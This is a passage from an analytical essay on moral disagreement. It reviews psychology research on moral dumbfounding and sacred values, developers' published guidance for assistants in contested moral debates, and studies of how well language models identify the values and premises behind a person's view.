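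McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), objected that people can agree with a reason that had no influence on them. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!", although the crowds were not why Pat decided to stay at home.

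They therefore counted a reason only if people both endorsed it and mentioned it when asked to explain their judgement in their own words. For reasons about harm, they later also required people to apply the principle consistently, for example by disapproving of boxing too. In their largest study, 88 of 502 people said that the siblings' act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed a reason, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 84 people remained, and nine of them gave this answer. When they excluded only those whose reasons met the stricter rule, 345 people remained, and 69 of them gave this answer.

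The boxing requirement seems too strict. Boxers agree to the risk and train for it, so someone can enjoy a boxing match and still disapprove of what Julie and Mark did because it might damage a family. McHugh and colleagues admit that people may have narrower principles about harm. But they found that 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the act endorsed one of the reasons for condemning it. This supports their main objection, because it means people often endorse a reason without making the judgement it is supposed to explain.

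Researchers cited the original study for years before anyone directly replicated it, and it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews and again found dumbfounding. In two later computer-based samples, 20 and 16 percent of people admitted having no reason. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found the same response in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. So it is well established that some people admit to having no reason for a moral judgement, but not that most people do. In the original study, 68 percent didn't call the act OK at the end, but that figure includes anyone who still had a reason. Researchers still dispute whether people who admit to having no reason really lack one.

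McHugh and colleagues suggest that people become dumbfounded about acts they have learned to call wrong without discussing why. People rarely debate taboos, for example. In 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. If someone learned a judgement this way, their failure to explain it doesn't show whether they would keep it or give it up after thinking about it for the first time.

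These studies also raise a problem for the assisted-dying exchange, in which the assistant asked the user to imagine that no patient felt any pressure and the user still objected. The user may have gone along with the supposition without believing it, as most of Royzman's students did. If so, the objection could still have rested on the worry about pressure, and the assistant would have been wrong to think it had removed that worry. The assistant could check by asking, "When I asked you to suppose that nobody felt pressured, could you believe it, or did it still seem likely that some people would?" It should also make clear that earlier reasons still count, so that the user doesn't drop them just to cooperate.

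### "No benefit could ever justify it"

People sometimes say they would not give up a value for any benefit, however large. Psychologists call such values *protected* or *sacred*. If two people hold protected values that conflict, they seem to have nothing to discuss.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how firmly people hold to the claim that a value is absolute. People who had made this claim would often accept a trade-off if the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit, and many qualified the claim after thinking about counterexamples. This suggests that people who say "never" often have only ordinary cases in mind.

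McHugh's studies of dumbfounding found a similar effect. Participants rated two people who take part in an activity that could harm either of them. Those who had already answered questions about boxing or contact sports judged this less harshly than those who had not. The effect appeared in a sample of 111 people and again in the sample of 502. Like Baron and Leshner's work, this shows that a single familiar example can soften a general moral judgement, but it isn't a replication, because nobody had said that avoiding harm was an absolute value.

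*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, examines why people refuse such trade-offs. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a large sum to save a boy's life or use the money for the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a *taboo trade-off* because it sets a sacred value against money. Participants thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide than of one who decided quickly, even when both chose to save the boy. In another version, the administrator could save only one of two boys. This is a *tragic trade-off* because there is a sacred value on each side. Here participants approved of taking longer to decide.

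Someone may refuse to discuss a trade-off because considering it seems shameful. Their refusal is weak evidence of what they would choose if they had to. Suppose a user says that nobody can put a price on a life. If an assistant asks what price would be high enough, the user will probably be offended and may defend the rule more firmly. The assistant could instead ask, "If a hospital could pay for one patient's very expensive treatment or use the same money to save several other patients, what should it do?" Both options save lives, so the user may find that they already accept some limits on spending.

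When an assistant asks someone for an exception to a value they hold, it shouldn't read too much into the answer. Royzman's students said things they didn't believe because they thought the interviewer expected it, and the person may offer an exception for the same reason. Even if the exception is real, they may still hold a qualified version of the value that conflicts with what the other person values.

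### Misjudging the other side

Sometimes a user understands their own values but misjudges their opponent's. The user might say, "My sister just doesn't think life matters," which would leave the two of them little to discuss if it were true. But the sister may care about life a great deal and think that caring about it is compatible with letting a dying patient choose.

Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt measured this kind of mistake in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012). They asked 2,212 people in the United States how much moral concerns such as compassion, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority matter. Some answered for themselves, and others answered as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. Everyone answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare people's guesses about each group with its members' own answers.

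Participants correctly believed that, on average, liberals cared more about compassion and fairness, and conservatives cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. But people on both sides overestimated these differences. They exaggerated about their own side as well as their opponents, so hostility alone doesn't explain the mistake. Liberals were the least accurate about both groups.

In an earlier study, published in 1995, Robert Robinson, Dacher Keltner and colleagues similarly found that supporters and opponents of abortion rights overestimated how far apart their views were. The general tendency to exaggerate therefore doesn't depend on one questionnaire. The finding that liberals were the least accurate has weaker support, and may not hold for other samples or countries. Neither study shows that a particular user is wrong about a particular opponent, and a user who has known their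 sister for fifty years may understand her very well.

Group loyalty can make these mistakes harder to correct. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* that disputes bound up with people's identities often contain disputed factual claims. "The Covid-19 lockdowns were an overreaction" sounds like a factual claim, but people may accept or reject it because of how they rank freedom against public health. People can also describe a factual disagreement as a conflict between their side's values and the other side's. The researchers analyzed examples, so their account doesn't show how common either pattern is.

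To find out whether party loyalty is influencing a user's view, an assistant could ask, "Would you think the same about this bill if the party you usually vote against had proposed it?" A user who supports their own party's bill may say yes without knowing whether that is true, because people aren't always aware of what influences them. Answers about the other person's view are easier to check. If a user disagrees with their sister about assisted dying, the assistant could ask, "How would your sister explain her view, and would she agree with your description of it?" A user who doesn't know can ask her. She may say that she is terrified of dying in pain and has never thought about whether a life is ours to end.

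## What developers tell assistants to do in moral disputes

An assistant that could tell a false belief from a basic value would still need instructions about what to do next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its instructions for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI described the Spec as partly a target, which it uses to train and test its models. The Spec is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but weaker evidence of how they do behave.

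OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since the summer of 2026. The August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). The October 29 revision reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, but kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz reviewed the changes and found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The worked examples in the October 27, 2025 edition are therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants assistants to do in a moral dispute.

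### Verdicts, context and false neutrality

In that edition, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant never to steer users toward an agenda of its own. Steering includes manipulating people, hiding relevant facts and emphasizing some viewpoints over others. It also includes refusing to discuss a controversial topic, because OpenAI thinks silence supports the status quo. So an assistant can't refuse to discuss assisted dying because the conversation is hard. It may stop arguing, but it should still answer the user's questions.

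On a factual question, an assistant should follow the evidence. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that these are wrong, because they violate fundamental human rights.

OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. If a user asks whether tall people should be free to play sports, the assistant should say yes, and answering "This is a complex question" counts as a violation. The rule applies where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", so the assistant must judge whether a perspective is valid. Even when the rule applies, the assistant should not condemn people wholesale or try to persuade the user.

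The example about tall people is too easy to be much help. Learning to answer the sports question teaches a model little about how to discuss eating meat. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the October revision have overdetermined answers.

OpenAI wants its assistant to present the strongest arguments for each significant view on a topic, and to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. These two measures usually agree in science but can easily differ in ethics. For example, few people are strict pacifists, but that is little indication of how good the arguments for pacifism are.

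One of OpenAI's examples concerns affirmative action, which Fogelin also used as an example. A user asks whether the assistant believes in it. In one approved answer, the assistant says that supporters want to make up for historical inequalities between groups, while critics object to favoring people for their group identity over their individual characteristics. It then asks, "What's your take on it?" The assistant has described the clash between group claims and individual claims that Fogelin thought nobody could settle. Its question gives it a chance to find out whether this user's view depends on that clash or on a belief about, say, how many students quotas affect.

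### "Taxes are bad. Change my mind."

OpenAI gives no general rule about when an assistant should stop arguing, but two of its examples address this. In the first, a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." OpenAI wants the assistant to make a case for taxes, beginning with the public services that taxes fund. The assistant breaks the rules if it replies that the user is entitled to their opinion and that it isn't there to convince them. The user asked for an argument, and OpenAI permits most persuasion on request.

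In the second example, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the assistant has mentioned the scientific consensus. This time OpenAI approves of the answer "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" The user has shown no interest in the facts, so the assistant keeps its position without pushing. In another version, the user mentions that the horizon looks flat, and the assistant explains why, adding that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts.

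Almost the same sentence is a violation in one conversation and a good answer in the other because the users want different things from the conversation. If the test were whether argument could settle the question, OpenAI's two judgments would be reversed, since evidence can settle the shape of the Earth, whereas people's views on taxes depend partly on values. When nobody has asked for an argument, the assistant may briefly point out a problem, but it should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". Users can also end a debate. If a user says, after a long and frustrating conversation, that they don't want to hear about both sides, the assistant should frame its answers from that user's perspective.

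*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October revision lets the model take a side when asked. Newsroom America explains that the request must be explicit, and that the model should not infer it from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

When a user says "change my mind," the assistant therefore shouldn't stop at its first reply, but it may stop later. Suppose the user answers that they know what taxes pay for, and that taking people's money without their consent is theft. A longer list of public services would comply with the request but wouldn't address the objection. The assistant could ask whether a tax would still be theft if everyone who paid it had voted for it. If the user says no, they can discuss what counts as consent. If the user says yes, and says the same about a tax that would save thousands of lives, the assistant may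 have few arguments left. It can then admit this and explain what it thinks the underlying disagreement is. OpenAI's objection to refusing wouldn't apply, because the assistant has tried to change the user's mind.

OpenAI's approved answer is weak in a different way, because the assistant starts arguing before it knows why the user objects to taxes. Under OpenAI's own guidance on ambiguous requests, the assistant should usually attempt the task and ask for missing information in the same reply. Here it could offer one argument and ask whether the user objects to how governments spend the money or to taxation itself.

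### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to be even-handed in political discussion, which means giving opposing views equal depth, engagement and quality of treatment. Its November 2025 evaluation of this, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposite political sides, for example by requesting one essay in favor of stricter gun laws and another against them. A language model grades the replies on even-handedness, whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives, and whether the assistant refused.

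Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading and might have favored its own way of answering, so Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 also grade replies to a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over the even-handedness of Meta's Llama 4, and Anthropic's staff read the replies to find out why. GPT-5 had passed some pairs of replies that Claude had marked down. In some of these, one reply was polite and neutral but did little more than acknowledge that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. In others, one side got a noticeably better argument.

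Claude's stricter standard seems right for the polite replies. A user who asks for an argument and is told that people have different perspectives has been refused, which is unfair if a user on the other side gets a full essay. But some of the gap between Claude's grades and GPT-5's may have a technical cause. Anthropic could read the probabilities behind Claude's grades but only the grades that GPT-5 wrote out, so it could not set exactly the same pass mark for both.

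The evaluation is large but narrow in scope. Its topics center on United States politics, and the models date from 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Each test is also limited to one prompt and one reply. An assistant can stop too early in one reply, but pressing too long takes several, and a single reply cannot show whether the assistant would notice that a user's reasons had changed.

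Comparing replies in pairs also works less well when the two users differ in more than their politics. If one prompt relies on a false claim and its counterpart does not, a good assistant would correct only the first user. A grader looking for equal treatment could easily mistake this difference for bias.

### The topic and the user's reasons

OpenAI's rules sort moral questions mostly by topic and by how much people agree about them. Anthropic also chose its prompts by topic. Sen's suppositions and Chalmers's method of elimination are instead ways to find out what a particular person's view is based on.

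By the end of the assisted-dying exchange, both approaches support leaving the user's principle alone. OpenAI doesn't want the assistant to take a stance on euthanasia. The user has also held to the conviction that a life is not ours to end through every change of fact the assistant could think of, so another argument against it would probably achieve little.

Suppose another user opposes an assisted-dying bill because they believe it would let relatives decide for a patient who can't speak. The bill actually requires patients to ask for themselves, twice, and the user would support it if they knew that. An assistant could follow the euthanasia rule by describing various countries' laws and different cultures' views without correcting the user's mistake, which would take only one sentence about the bill.

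OpenAI's other rules work well in this case if the user states the false belief. OpenAI encourages the assistant to correct factual errors gently, and considers it a lie of omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. The August update on false premises presumably helps too. But a user who asks only whether assisted dying should be legal gives the assistant nothing to correct, so the assistant has to ask what the user thinks the bill would do.

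The approaches can also lead to different responses on a topic where nearly everybody agrees. A user asks whether slavery should be legal, and the assistant says that slavery is wrong. The user agrees that the slave trade was monstrous, because nobody consented to it, but thinks adults own themselves and should be free to sell themselves for life. The assistant objects that poor people would sign out of desperation, and the user says the law could restrict such contracts to the rich. The assistant adds that people change over forty years and may bitterly regret signing, and the user answers that some parents regret having children. After a few more rounds, they may find no factual disagreement left, but the user still thinks, unlike most people, that a person's freedom is their own to give away.

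If the assistant goes by topic, it already has its answer and no particular need to ask about the user's reasons. If it looks at those reasons, it finds what may plausibly be a bedrock moral disagreement on a question where OpenAI wants a plain verdict. It can keep the verdict, since two people can disagree at bedrock without being equally right. But repeating that slavery is wrong won't persuade this user, who has already agreed that historical slavery was wrong.

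The two approaches mostly answer different questions, so the contrast between them is less sharp than it first appears, and an assistant can use both. The topic helps the assistant decide whether to give a verdict, while the user's reasons help it decide whether more argument is worth the user's time and what that argument should be about.

OpenAI's October revision seems to leave room for this. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Spec in which OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. That is close to Sen's test, although OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user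 may regret sending. OpenAI adds that the model must not treat its prediction of someone's decision as a decision they have already made. So an assistant may tell the user what the assisted-dying bill requires, but it shouldn't assume that they now support it.

### Why developers sort by topic

A model might in theory work out from general principles how to handle a political debate. OpenAI defends its default rules partly by arguing that doing this in the middle of a conversation is impractical and makes the model's behavior harder to predict. Rules about topics are also easier for outsiders to check. A journalist can ask an assistant about euthanasia fifty times and count how often it takes a side, but would find it much harder to check whether it had correctly judged what fifty users' views rest on.

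Fairness also matters, and OpenAI names it among the ideals behind its rule on objectivity. If an assistant sorted disputes only by people's reasons, a user who gave five reasons might face five objections, while one who said only "it's just wrong" would face none. The assistant might also be quicker to suspect a false belief on one political side than on the other. These risks are good grounds for judging users' reasons carefully but weaker grounds for ignoring them, since giving everyone the same answer is not obviously fair to the user who has misread the bill.

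OpenAI also appeals to autonomy. It regards forming opinions as a core part of a person's identity, and writes that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Since its models talk with hundreds of millions of people, even a slight push could affect public opinion. This is a strong reason not to volunteer an opinion on euthanasia, but a much weaker reason not to ask what someone thinks a bill would do, because a person who opposes a bill because they misunderstand it isn't well placed to decide for themselves.

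The protection for autonomy also has a gap. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can tell the assistant to argue one side of an issue, such as the case against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know. Such an assistant could keep defending its position whatever the user said, and the user might conclude that they had reached a bedrock disagreement when the assistant was only following an instruction.

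## How well models recognize what a moral dispute rests on

Asking about a user's reasons only helps if the assistant can make sense of the answers. In the assisted-dying exchange, it would need to do four things:

- notice that people disagree about assisted dying
- name the values on each side, such as protecting life and letting patients choose
- separate factual premises, such as the prediction that patients will feel pressured, from evaluative ones
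- judge whether this user's principle is basic or depends on some other belief.

Researchers have studied how models handle contested cases and which values the models mention. They have done less work on whether models can tell different kinds of premise apart, and almost none on whether models can identify which premises are basic for a particular person. Many of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

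### Noticing that people disagree

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used these posts to compare models' moral verdicts with people's. They had a model rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 each. They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared how often the models and the people called the act acceptable.

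The share of answers judging an act acceptable differed between people and the GPT models by about 25 percentage points on average, as it would if 60 percent of people and 85 percent of a model's answers judged the act acceptable. The average gap was 28 points for Claude models and 22 for a mixed panel of models, which had the smallest gap. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed. When people split almost evenly, it rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because the models often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable". Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender did not narrow the gap.

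Russo and colleagues measured how much a model's verdicts varied but did not ask it to estimate how people would divide, so their result doesn't show that the models were unaware of the disagreement. Someone who thinks an act is fine could say so 32 times and still know that half their neighbors would object. The result is still a warning about assistants that answer with a single verdict, since a user could get the same confident answer every time on a question that divides people evenly.

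A model's inconsistency may be a sign that a case is contested. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 posts from the same forum. If a model gave varying verdicts on an unedited story, it was more likely to change its verdict after an edit. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. A developer could therefore ask a model the same question several times and treat mixed answers as a reason to examine the case more closely. But the answers may vary because the story leaves something out rather than because values conflict. Consistent answers are even weaker evidence that people agree, because models can repeat one verdict on a story that divides people evenly.

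### Naming the values on each side

Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons people and models gave into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but only 35.2 percent of people's. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models mostly named values that people also care about. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's, while people more often brought up child welfare, communication and inclusion.

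The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because 32 different people wrote the human reasons for a typical dilemma. One person who answered 32 times might also rely on a few favorite values. In addition, the models had to defend a verdict, and might have named more values if asked why others would disagree.

To widen the range, the researchers developed *Dynamic Moral Profiling*, which gives a model a different set of values each time it answers:

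1. They count how often people mention each value across all the dilemmas. This gives an overall distribution, *G₀*.
2. For each topic *t*, such as family or work, they estimate a separate distribution, *Gₜ* ~ Dirichlet(*αG₀*). The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way of generating sets of proportions. The number *α*, which they set to 10, controls how closely each topic follows the overall pattern.
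3. For each answer, they draw a small profile from the topic's distribution, such as three values with weights that add up to one.
4. They tell the model to judge the dilemma using that profile.

This cut the average gap between models' and people's verdicts from 22 points with the mixed panel to 8. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values now made up 51.3 percent of the models' mentions of values. Profiles built from a few broad categories, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement.

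These gains show that models can argue from a wider range of values when given them, but not that models can find those values themselves, because the profiles came from human reasons in the same dataset. The method also works by topic, so an assistant could use it to recognize that some people oppose assisted dying out of duty to their family, but not to determine whether a particular user does.

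### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also agree with someone's verdict but be wrong about their reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short scenarios and, for many of them, to choose reasons from a fixed list. Three people judged each scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched their majority verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time.

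Agreement on moral principles was measured by overlap, which is the number of principles both parties chose divided by the number either chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is one third. The average overlap between people and models was 0.350 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.235 for scenarios about duties and excuses.

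People's agreement with each other was not much higher than these scores, with an overlap of 0.420 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.265 for duties and excuses. The three leading models agreed with one another far more, at 0.687 and 0.478. Asking a second model what a user's view is based on may therefore add little, since it will tend to give the same answer as the first.

People and models differed most clearly in why they rejected excuses. In one scenario, someone asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the scenarios about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" and models most often chose "morally wrong". The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less than people did. Only five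 people took part, all with a broadly Central European background, so other groups might choose differently.

An assistant that mistakes a user's reasons can misjudge whether their moral judgement is basic. Suppose a user thinks it would be wrong to move their father into a care home because they promised him he could stay at home. They would stop objecting if they learned that he no longer wanted to hold them to the promise. The assistant, which doesn't know about the promise, agrees that the move would be wrong. It assumes the user fears their father would be unhappy, and asks whether the move would still be wrong if he liked it there. When the user says yes, the assistant might wrongly conclude that no fact would change their mind.

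Studies based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few broad "foundations", suggest where such mistakes may be common. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models with a sample of Americans. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. Larger models tended to differ more from people. A lack of the relevant concepts doesn't seem to explain these differences, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal representations of 14 open models distinguish the foundations in ways that match human labels. An assistant may therefore recognize a user's explicit appeal to loyalty but be slower to suspect an unstated one.

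### Users' values in real conversations

In Anthropic's study *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 user conversations with Claude, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies relied more on interpretation than on facts. Claude models then labeled the values in each conversation and how Claude had responded to the user's values.

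The user's values came up in 64.3 percent of these conversations. The published percentages for each response are shares of the whole sample, so the last column below divides them by 64.3 percent.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all sampled conversations | Share of those where the user's values came up |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
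| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

When users expressed values, Claude supported those values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Strong resistance was most typical when users expressed values such as rule-breaking or moral nihilism, often while asking for harmful content. Reframing, in which Claude acknowledged a concern but suggested another way of looking at it, was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships.

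Most of these conversations may not have been moral disputes. The most common user value was authenticity, which often came up when people wanted help with marketing or fiction. Claude could support that value just by doing the task well. The high rate of support is therefore weak evidence of how Claude treats a user who opposes assisted dying.

Reframing is more relevant, but harder to interpret. If a user says that honesty requires them to tell their sister everything, Claude might reply that they seem to want to be close to her again. Claude may have identified what the user cares about or replaced it with a value that is easier to discuss, and the reply would be labeled reframing either way. Huang and colleagues also counted the values that users stated outright and found none in 54.9 percent of the conversations, so an assistant will often have to ask what a user values.

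### Separating facts from values

Models can do a rough version of this sorting. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues used a filter to separate conversations that relied on facts from those that needed interpretation, and human reviewers found it was right 94 percent of the time. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used GPT-5.1 to sort posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, into claims about value (44.7 percent), fact (28.0 percent) and policy (27.3 percent).

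An assistant needs to classify the user's individual premises to decide what to ask next. One label for a whole post or conversation is too coarse for this. For example, "Assisted dying should stay illegal" is a policy claim whether the user is worried about pressure on patients or believes that a life is not ours to end.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to identify what disagreements about the risks of AI rest on, using debates from Lex Fridman's podcast. Two models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third combined their results. The models labeled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation. They then compared guests with opposing conclusions and marked where the guests' premises conflicted. The paper calls a conflict a *root* if it is independent of the others, and *derivative*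 if it would disappear once a root was settled.

Most of the conflicts were about how the world works or what will happen. In the debate over whether AI could wipe out humanity, causal claims and forecasts made up about two thirds of the roots of conflict, and evaluations made up 11.1 percent. Evaluations made up 6.7 percent in the debate about jobs and a third in the debate about AI companions, although the companion debate was small and the figure is uncertain. In one pairing from that debate, the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argued that talking to an AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this but thought real human contact was preferable.

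This is the closest published work to a test for bedrock, but a root isn't necessarily bedrock. Someone might prefer human contact because they believe that people with AI companions gradually lose their friends. If they never mention this belief on the podcast, their preference looks like a root even though it is a derived value judgement. The models identified roots by working out what would happen if other conflicts were settled, and this was not checked with the guests.

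Unstated values are a particular problem because speakers left 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises implicit, and the models had to infer them. Two people checked the extracted arguments of thirty speakers, which guards somewhat against mistakes. But a plausible guess about someone's values can still be wrong, and an assistant has the advantage of being able to ask users what they value.

*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sorts disagreements into conflicts of value, different definitions, gaps in assumptions, and different priorities among shared values. This list is close to what an assistant needs. The tool compares six fixed worldviews, such as libertarian and religious-conservative. People who tried it rated its explanations 4.07 out of 5 for ease of understanding, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations were correct. A user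 may also fit none of the profiles. The user who thinks a life is not ours to end had not been to church in thirty years, and a religious-conservative profile might have led the assistant to explain their view by a belief they no longer held.

### Finding what a conclusion turns on

An assistant could save time if it could tell at the outset which questions mattered most. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this for their own forecasts. The paper defines a *crux* as a question that a model answers inconsistently and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, made nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games. It also read the scouting reports behind the forecasts and listed the cruxes it expected. The researchers compared this list with the questions on which the forecasts differed.

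For one game, the model expected free throws to matter, but its forecasts differed on other points, such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. To compare the two lists fairly, the researchers pooled 25 items from each and grouped those with the same meaning. Of these groups, 13.4 percent contained items from both lists, compared with 39.2 percent when the researchers shuffled the items between the lists.

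Shuffling shows how much the lists would overlap if both came from the same source, so the low score means that the model predicted different questions from the ones its forecasts depended on. It doesn't mean that the model would have done better by guessing. A second set of 15 questions about world events gave a similar result, although the model had to predict its cruxes without seeing the web searches used for the forecasts. For the basketball games, cruxes taken from one finished forecast came much closer to the shuffled level, at 18.8 percent compared with 25.1 percent.

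Stronger models may not do this well either. Reber and colleagues also report results from CruxBench, which scores a crux by how much a prediction market moves once the question is settled. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the moment at random.

None of this involved moral questions, and a person's reasons may be easier or harder to predict than a model's. Still, it suggests that an assistant shouldn't rely on a list of cruxes it drew up before hearing the user's argument. For assisted dying, such a list would probably include safeguards and palliative care. But the user's view of the law depended partly on whether people would come to see the sick as not worth the trouble, and that concern came up only after the assistant asked what would be lost.

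### Judging what is basic for a particular user

To judge whether a value is basic, an assistant has to predict how the user would respond if their other beliefs changed. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used replies from ChangeMyView, where people who change their minds mark the reply that persuaded them. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one to the same post that had not, and asked eight models to judge each reply separately.

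The models did little better than chance. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. They were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, since half the replies had succeeded. The models did about equally badly on claims of fact, value and policy.

Their mistakes also depended on the role the researchers gave them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it was far too easy to persuade. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer, it wrongly expected replies to fail much more often than it wrongly expected them to succeed, as did the other seven models. An assistant that judges a user as an observer might similarly underestimate how open they are to changing their mind.

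When judging what persuades people, the models also favored replies that stayed close to the original post, but posters were more likely to change their minds after a reply that brought in new material. An assistant that chose its questions this way could keep going over what the user had already said and miss a new consideration that would have changed the user's mind.

The task was harder than a conversation in some ways, because the models were given only one post and one reply and couldn't ask the poster questions. Some posters may also have been partly persuaded by a reply without marking it. The task was not quite a test of basic values, because a poster might change their mind after learning a fact, seeing a comparison or noticing that they had used a word in two senses. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could identify which of these had happened. Still, a model that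 can't predict whether a reply will change a person's mind probably can't identify which values that person would keep whatever facts they learned. It is safer for the assistant to ask the user than to rely on its own prediction.

### A model's report of its own starting points

When the assistant is a party to the dispute, it may also have to say where its own view comes from. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give reasons to distrust such reports. They changed how each story was told without changing its conflict, and checked whether GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B gave the same verdicts. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as changed without any edits. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 percent.

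The format of the request mattered at least as much. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8 percent of verdicts on unedited stories changed. When they gave a model the story without asking for a judgement, 55 percent changed, and the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 percent to 9.2 percent. Format also affected models that reason at length before answering, which changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts.

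In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first said that nobody was at fault. They blamed him after the researchers replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." DeepSeek explained that he should have respected her autonomy. Her autonomy was just as much at stake before the edit, but someone who read only that answer might think autonomy was the model's starting point.

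A changed verdict doesn't prove that a model's underlying values have changed. A person with firm principles can waver over a borderline case, and verdicts on borderline cases changed most often here. Yu and colleagues also found some stable structure, since they could shift models' moral answers predictably by strengthening the internal representation of a particular moral foundation. But a model that distinguishes care from loyalty may still not consistently rank one above the other.

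An assistant that says "I start from the value of autonomy" is probably claiming too much. It could instead say "The argument I've been making puts the patient's choice first", which describes this conversation and leaves open what the model would say in another one. Developers could test whether the model consistently starts from that value by changing the facts in some versions of a case and only the wording in others. If rewording alone changes the answer, they can't tell much from a change that follows a new fact.

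### What a test for bedrock would need

None of these studies has a model decide whether a moral dispute is bedrock. A search found no published test that does, although one may exist.

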